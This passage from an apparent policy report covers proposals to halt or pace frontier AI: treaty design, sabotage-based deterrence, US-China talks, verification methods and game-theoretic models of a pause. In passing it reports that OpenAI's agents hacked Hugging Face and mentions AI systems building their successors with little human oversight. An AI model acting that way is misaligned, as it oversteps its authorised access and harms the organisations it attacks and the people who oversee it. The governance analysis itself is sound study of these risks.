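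Security Council approval would be a much stronger legal basis, because the Council's decisions can bind every UN member. For example, it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after North Korea had left the NPT. If the United States and China led the agreement, neither would be likely to veto a resolution, but Russia, Britain or France still could. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave all five permanent Security Council members seats on a 15-member governing council, which might have made their support easier to get than a council of two would. Its drafters acknowledged that they were not well versed in international law.

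### The risk of war with a nuclear-armed outsider

Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and any of them might refuse to join. The book's online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, accepts that members might have to attack a determined non-member. It argues that saving humanity would justify the attack even if the other side escalated to war.

This argument depends on how likely the project is to succeed and how dangerous success would be. Suppose, for illustration, that striking a nuclear-armed country's data centre would stop the project but have a 20% chance of starting a war that killed a quarter of humanity. The expected loss from the strike would be 5% of humanity. If a government thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, striking would reduce the expected loss only if the project had more than a 50% chance of success.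 If the government were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, that threshold would fall to 5%.

Members with different views of the danger would therefore disagree about when to attack, and an outsider could easily misjudge what they would do. Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit partly to avoid such mistakes. But a nuclear-armed government might still expect members to back down, especially if it thought superintelligence was safe and assumed the members privately agreed. Withholding chips is a more believable threat because it carries much less risk of war. Against a nuclear power that imports its chips, it would also probably work better than threatening an attack.

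### Leaving the agreement

A member could leave on the same grounds as under the NPT, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. Before leaving, it would have to destroy its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or place them under the council's control. After leaving, it would face the same measures as any other non-member. The rule is meant to prevent an exit like North Korea's.

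The withdrawal article would work only if the departing government cooperated. The United States, for example, would have to give up an enormous number of chips to leave properly. A president determined to resume frontier research would be more likely to ignore the article than to obey it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as "kill switches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries. Their draft includes neither. They would make leaving harder, but could also discourage governments from joining.

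### When should a halt end?

The draft has no expiry date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, jointly monitored project. These conditions are sensible but very open to dispute, and a country that was behind in AI might have a reason to keep saying they had not been met.

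Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the ozone agreements, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they mostly set rules for a member that wants to leave early. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement to limit training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

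Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice. He imagines a non-member that has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member could withdraw in time to stay ahead. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Finke and MIRI disagree about whether the greater danger is an outsider that is catching up or a member that leaves. A short notice period protects a member from the outsider but gives the other members less protection from a country that leaves. Four months would probably be too short to dismantle a large country's AI infrastructure. A fixed term might be easier for governments to accept, but developers could spend the final year preparing to resume. A member that wanted the agreement to end could also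 refuse every proposed condition.

Better algorithms would also weaken Finke's limit. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Algorithms might improve more slowly under an agreement, because researchers test new ones with large amounts of compute, but Finke's plan would still need research restrictions like MIRI's if members wanted to stop progress rather than slow it.

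### Why the plan needs both leading countries

MIRI's draft agreement depends on both the United States and China joining, unlike the middle-power proposal, which starts without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Together with their allies, the two control nearly all of the AI chip supply chain, and most other countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with at least one of them. If either stayed out, the other members could not completely cut off its chip supply or safely threaten to bomb it.

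Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a halt. They suggest starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by limits on training.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can unite against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These examples are better evidence that such alliances can form than that they can last. An AI halt might need to last for decades, but by MIRI's dates the longest of its seven examples lasted ten years. The Chinese civil war resumed after the fight against Japan.

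The members of those coalitions also faced a clear, external enemy. Many officials doubt that superintelligence is a threat at all, and the United States and China would each be joining forces with the country it thinks most likely to build superintelligence first. MIRI accepts that the threat is neither external in the usual sense nor clear to everyone, but expects it to become clearer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

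In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that needs no treaty. They expect rivals to hold back from building superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. States could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

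*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this may happen by default, since a government afraid of a rival's AI can attack it without a treaty. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Both conditions could fail, because satellites reveal little about what a data centre is computing, and companies are trying to protect their systems against hackers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the companies succeeded, governments could threaten only missile attacks, which would be much more dangerous.

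Critics of MAIM, including David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, doubt that governments would recognise the danger early enough to act. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that security officials will understand what is at stake. If a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would fear that it might lose control of the result. Other countries would have good reason to worry, but they would first have to find out that this was happening inside a foreign laboratory.

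MIRI's main objection to deterrence is that threats will not stop a leader who expects superintelligence to bring unlimited wealth and power. MIRI therefore wants to make superintelligence physically impossible to build by controlling chips and research. Hendrycks and his colleagues also want to control chips, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. MIRI would apply its controls to the leading powers as well.

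In practice the two approaches overlap, because Scher and colleagues also call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The main difference is that under a treaty a country could let inspectors confirm that it was not racing, whereas under MAIM its rival would have to rely on spying and might sabotage a harmless project by mistake. MAIM could start much sooner, however, because it needs no negotiations. It offers little to smaller countries, which have no realistic way to disrupt work in American or Chinese laboratories.

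### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that safety advocates exaggerate the danger. They cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and stress AI's benefits for science, medicine and defence. Their paper came 18 months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an attack that makes loss of control less hypothetical, though it was very far from human extinction.

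They also expect binding agreements to fail. In their view, authoritarian states would cheat, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and governments would never allow enough access for proper checks. They add that countries can't agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means. The last objection is weak against MIRI's draft, because inspectors would count chips and training operations without having to agree on what values a model should have.

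The objection about cheating is stronger. MIRI would rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies rather than trust. Its draft would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for a monitored training run, but it permits less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, because governments would probably refuse full inspections there. A government that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of these sites.

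Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that the alternative is more dangerous for freedom, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They also say that many experts put the chance of extinction at 10%, which is far higher than the risks that regulators accept from nuclear power.

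Some AI safety researchers share much of MIRI's fear but oppose a broad research ban. They would build more capable models slowly, under international control, because experiments on those models might show how to make later ones safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, and that systems able to solve them may already be too dangerous to trust. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how difficult alignment is. A long halt would give researchers more time to find out, but they would have fewer capable models to study.

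MIRI also recognises that an incomplete halt could increase the danger by slowing careful countries while reckless ones continued. The 10% figure is therefore a good argument for an agreement only if its members can also stop projects in non-member countries. Otherwise, a country that has refused every safety rule might eventually build superintelligence.

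## The United States and China as rivals without a shared safety agreement

MIRI's draft cannot work unless both the United States and China join, but they have not agreed to any limits on AI development. The White House Accord covers no Chinese company, and the United States does not belong to WAICO, which China helped to found. Each government therefore sees the other's laboratories as the most important outside programme. Since 2024 their leaders have agreed on a few principles, a dialogue and a way to warn each other of AI accidents.

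### What the two governments have agreed

US and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported very limited consensus and no material outcome. According to its *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States sent security and technology specialists to discuss risks.

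In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the American one. The two governments have rarely agreed so closely since.

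Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but Asia Society notes that Washington issued no parallel statement. According to a Financial Times report carried by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, no formal talks had followed by mid-September.

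In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's state news agency called the talks constructive but mentioned no agreement on notification, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The US trade representative said the AI talks would not cover export controls on chips.

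On 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then called for AI to stay under human control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports. The two governments still published almost identical descriptions of the outcomes, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

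The U.S. and Chinese texts differed in one term. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), though the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference matters little for a hotline, but it could cause confusion in a treaty because most researchers use "super intelligence" much more narrowly than "AI".

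The accounts diverged more after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

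TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Seven weeks before the meeting, the US defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. American officials apparently see no conflict between the command and the understanding, which suggests that "human control" can be interpreted in many ways.

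### Why these steps are not arms control

Arms control limits the weapons that states may build, keep or use. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that make misunderstandings less likely. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, classes the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures because they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI.

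The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other's moves. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, and in 1987 they added permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. These centres began handling cyber incidents in 2013. President Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference.

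These measures gave two governments that distrusted each other a quick way to explain themselves, though none of them reduced either side's arsenal. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that it had promised under a European agreement called the Vienna Document.

China and the United States already have a military hotline, but it has a poor record. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites the China specialist Carla Freeman, who explains that Chinese officials will not talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. That could be too slow in an AI emergency, because an AI system could do serious damage in minutes.

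### What the incident channel would need

If AI agents like those that hacked Hugging Face entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's automated defences could also respond to suspicious activity in a way that the other country mistook for an attack. A hotline would let a government say an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a government that had ordered the attack might say the same, so the message would be much more convincing with records the other side could check.

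The US-China AI incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Before it can work, each government has to learn about incidents from its own companies. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic reporting rules, then technical staff to run the system and an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

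*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, points out that the United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House Accord does not require such reports either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has broad authority over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several ministries and has no central body for evaluating frontier risks.

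*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Asia Society expects a looser combination of expert exchanges and political oversight to emerge over at least a year or two.

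### Three ways to check a rival's AI with its consent

If the two countries agreed on limits, each would want to know whether the other was keeping to them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American, Chinese and other researchers, first turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

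Nobody can check a promise to "develop AI safely", but a company or government could make a narrower claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a claim that the model running on a particular set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain safety tests. Suppose an American company made this claim about a data centre, and China wanted to confirm it.

**Oversight** relies on auditors acceptable to both governments, who would read the test results, examine the data centre's records, interview staff and confirm that the company was running the version it had tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes similar work by independent auditors with deep, secure access to a developer's systems. This approach is the most mature, since safety institutes already test models and Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But these arrangements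 are domestic, and some are voluntary. Chinese rules also do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

China has a precedent for admitting foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* recounts that IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese regulators at civil nuclear sites. But China chose which sites to offer, and an AI auditor would probably see more commercially valuable secrets than a nuclear inspector does.

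**Proof** relies on cryptography, which can confirm a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The company would compute a "fingerprint" of the tested model, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one parameter. A protected computation could later show that the model on the chips had the same fingerprint, without revealing its parameters. Lawfare describes the general method, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

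Some recent chips, including the H100, can already do this on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Highly secret models would need much better security, and Chinese officials would have to trust a chip designed in America. Some people in China are interested in the approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that technical proof and outside tests are better than trusting what American companies say about themselves.

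**Infrastructure** relies on equipment in and around the data centre. Devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving the cluster of chips. Inspectors would later choose some of the recorded questions at random, run them through the tested model in a data centre that both countries trusted, and compare the answers with the record. If a different model had secretly produced 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

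*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of this type, which does not need a chip that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar combination of special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre. This approach is the least mature of the three, because engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the parts.

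All three approaches work only for data centres the other side already knows about, so the two governments would still need chip records, satellites and whistleblowers to find any others.

They would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* observes that neither number came from a technical calculation. More inspections would have given better assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The final treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. AI inspections would involve the same trade-off, and better AI tools would also help inspectors learn secrets that the inspections were not meant to reveal.

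### How long could a mutual pause hold?

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

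The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. A simplified version with constant research speed shows the effect. Call the gap 100 points, and suppose the follower closes 3.4 points a month through its own research and 13.3% of the remaining gap through diffusion. It starts at 16.7 points a month, fast enough to close the whole gap in six months. If the leader stops, however, the follower closes only about 69 points in that time and needs another six months for the rest:

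- Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where d is the share closed by diffusion each month and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research.
- With d = 0.133 and u = 13.3 ÷ 3.4 = 3.9, the answer is about 12 months.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because research speeds up only with the square root of compute, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumed improving its models after a year would face the same visible gap with twice the research capacity. It would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

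Gan then asks when a government would choose to cheat. In the example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. With a probability p of detection, cheating stops being profitable when:

- 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5, so p must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

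Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the follower catches up. As the available time shrinks, they need to monitor more intensively, and the cost rises. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the most monitoring they would pay for reaches a 32% chance of detection in 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and the pause then stops being worthwhile:

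| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, but doubling it prevents any pause from starting. The limit falls to 10.9 months either if the leader needs two months to restart its programme or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the two countries also froze the number of chips, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking, which is a good reason to combine a pause with limits on chips.

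Safety research can also extend the pause. In Gan's starting case, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and verified this, the chance of a catastrophe in a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk that the example assigns to cooperation. The pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The limit on the pause rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months, which is still much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test case.

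Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and offers no evidence for them, so the dates are not forecasts. The 32% chance of detection also assumes a government that weighs risks and benefits rationally. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection. The threat to restart could also fail to deter cheating. If a race were as dangerous as in the AI Futures scenario that Gan uses, with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, and a potential cheat would know this. At the assumed monitoring cost, a pause would then be sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

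As long as compute keeps growing, a monitoring system that is fast enough at the start of a pause may later be too slow. This conclusion is more reliable than the dates.

### The call to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development, according to the Institute for Progress. They were mainly worried that AI would soon do AI research by itself. Pacing is less drastic than MIRI's halt, because companies would slow down or redirect their most dangerous work while still improving their models.

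In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI or whether it would create severe risks. If pacing became necessary, they would want governments to set danger thresholds in advance. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

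They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments carried it out badly. They also don't want any policy to put more careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, which would be hard to avoid if China didn't slow down too. Fist and Khan recommend extending the American lead, partly to allow more time for safety work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position in an essay on 12 September. He called for a slowdown by leading American laboratories but wanted to protect their lead by restricting China's access to chips. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from training their models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world".

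### Would a deal bind only the United States?

Vice President JD Vance raised the main objection when he asked whether China would also pause if the United States did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* quotes his answer, that he did not know. Critics of a deal fear that American companies would obey it while Chinese companies secretly cheated.

Whether verification could prevent this depends on what the deal covers. Inspectors could eventually confirm which model was running in a declared data centre, or how much computing power a declared training run used. A ban on all research that improves AI would be much harder to check, because a small team can work on new algorithms with few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The objection is therefore strong against a complete pause like the one in Gan's model,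 and weaker against a few specific limits.

The difference between the two political systems makes the problem worse, because a secret violation would be easier to hide in China than in the United States, where journalists, courts or Congress might expose it. But this also gives the United States a reason to want inspections, since it would probably learn more from them than China would. *Proving the Negative* points out that the country in the lead would have less reason to accept monitoring if it expected a small advantage to become permanent.

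Another reply is that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States in some respects. China requires some public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, while American testing of frontier models is voluntary. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America criticises the claim that China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. She says opponents of American AI rules use this claim to block them. A September report linked to China's internet regulator also covered attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control. But Sacks acknowledges that official reviews of AI models mainly check whether they comply with censorship. These rules show that Chinese officials take some of the same dangers seriously, but they don't show that China would keep to a treaty.

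The leader might also gain from a short pause without any deal. In Gan's model, it could stop for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. A pause of that length would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length would cut it only slightly more, to 27%. After pausing alone for 12 months, however, the leader would have no lead left and could not safely wait any longer.

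These figures also assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can remove the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79% instead of 7%, because the second country later completes its own risky development. So even a verified pause may achieve little unless the two countries also agree on what happens when it ends. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would put less effort into identical commitments, and argues that improving both countries' ability to build AI safely matters far more.

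### Chinese fears of containment

Many Chinese officials and researchers suspect that American safety proposals are also meant to keep China behind. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, Xi criticised export controls on advanced technology as "small yard, high fences". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States, but that after Amodei's essay there seemed to be less room for cooperation than they had expected. She thinks tying safety to national security makes cooperation harder.

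American policy gives them some grounds for this suspicion. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration to protect their AI supply chains. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Bessent said after the meeting that American companies had to stay ahead because Chinese models were dangerous.

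Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators widely believe more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. A pause would be a more basic problem for China because it would hold both countries at their current levels and preserve the American lead. China might accept this if it feared losing control of AI, but it would have an obvious reason to ask for something in return.

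Gan's model suggests that the most natural offer, more advanced chips, would make a pause harder to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the main example. Halving the assumed cost of verification would solve part of this problem, because even these more equal rivals could then start a pause.

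For now, Chinese experts tend to favour smaller steps. One Tsinghua researcher quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers work such as joint exercises, common definitions and communication about incidents, focused on narrow risks that both countries clearly share. Such work would not require China to accept permanent second place, but it also would not slow either country's most dangerous research.

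### Could the leader promise restraint?

A country that is behind in AI may fear what the leading country would do with very powerful AI as much as it fears an accident. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a case in which the United States gains such a large advantage that it could threaten the survival of rival states. They stress that this may never be technically possible. But if China or Russia believed it was about to happen, they might attack first. The United States could make an attack less likely by convincing them that it would not use AI to destroy them.

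Promises are easy to make, so rivals need a reason to believe them. One method is to make a promise damaging to break, which political scientists call "tying hands". A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking that pledge. The United States could also write the same commitment into the rules that govern how its AI models behave, or try to make an attack physically difficult. Patell and Guest call the last option a foreclosure guarantee.

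They identify two reasons why ordinary promises might fail:

- **Power would shift.** A penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country with overwhelming AI. Other states could hardly punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.
- **Intentions could change.** A sincere president might have an aggressive successor, or the same president might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

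After the Iran nuclear deal collapsed, China could reasonably expect a US promise about AI to last only as long as the president who made it stayed in office, unless other institutions could also enforce it.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States could hardly reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it. A real Chinese government would probably be less certain. It might doubt that AI could bring such an advantage, that the United States would gain it first, or that the United States would want to destroy it. It might also expect to catch up within a few years. In that case, even a partly credible American promise might be enough to prevent a war, because the promise would only have to last until China had caught up.
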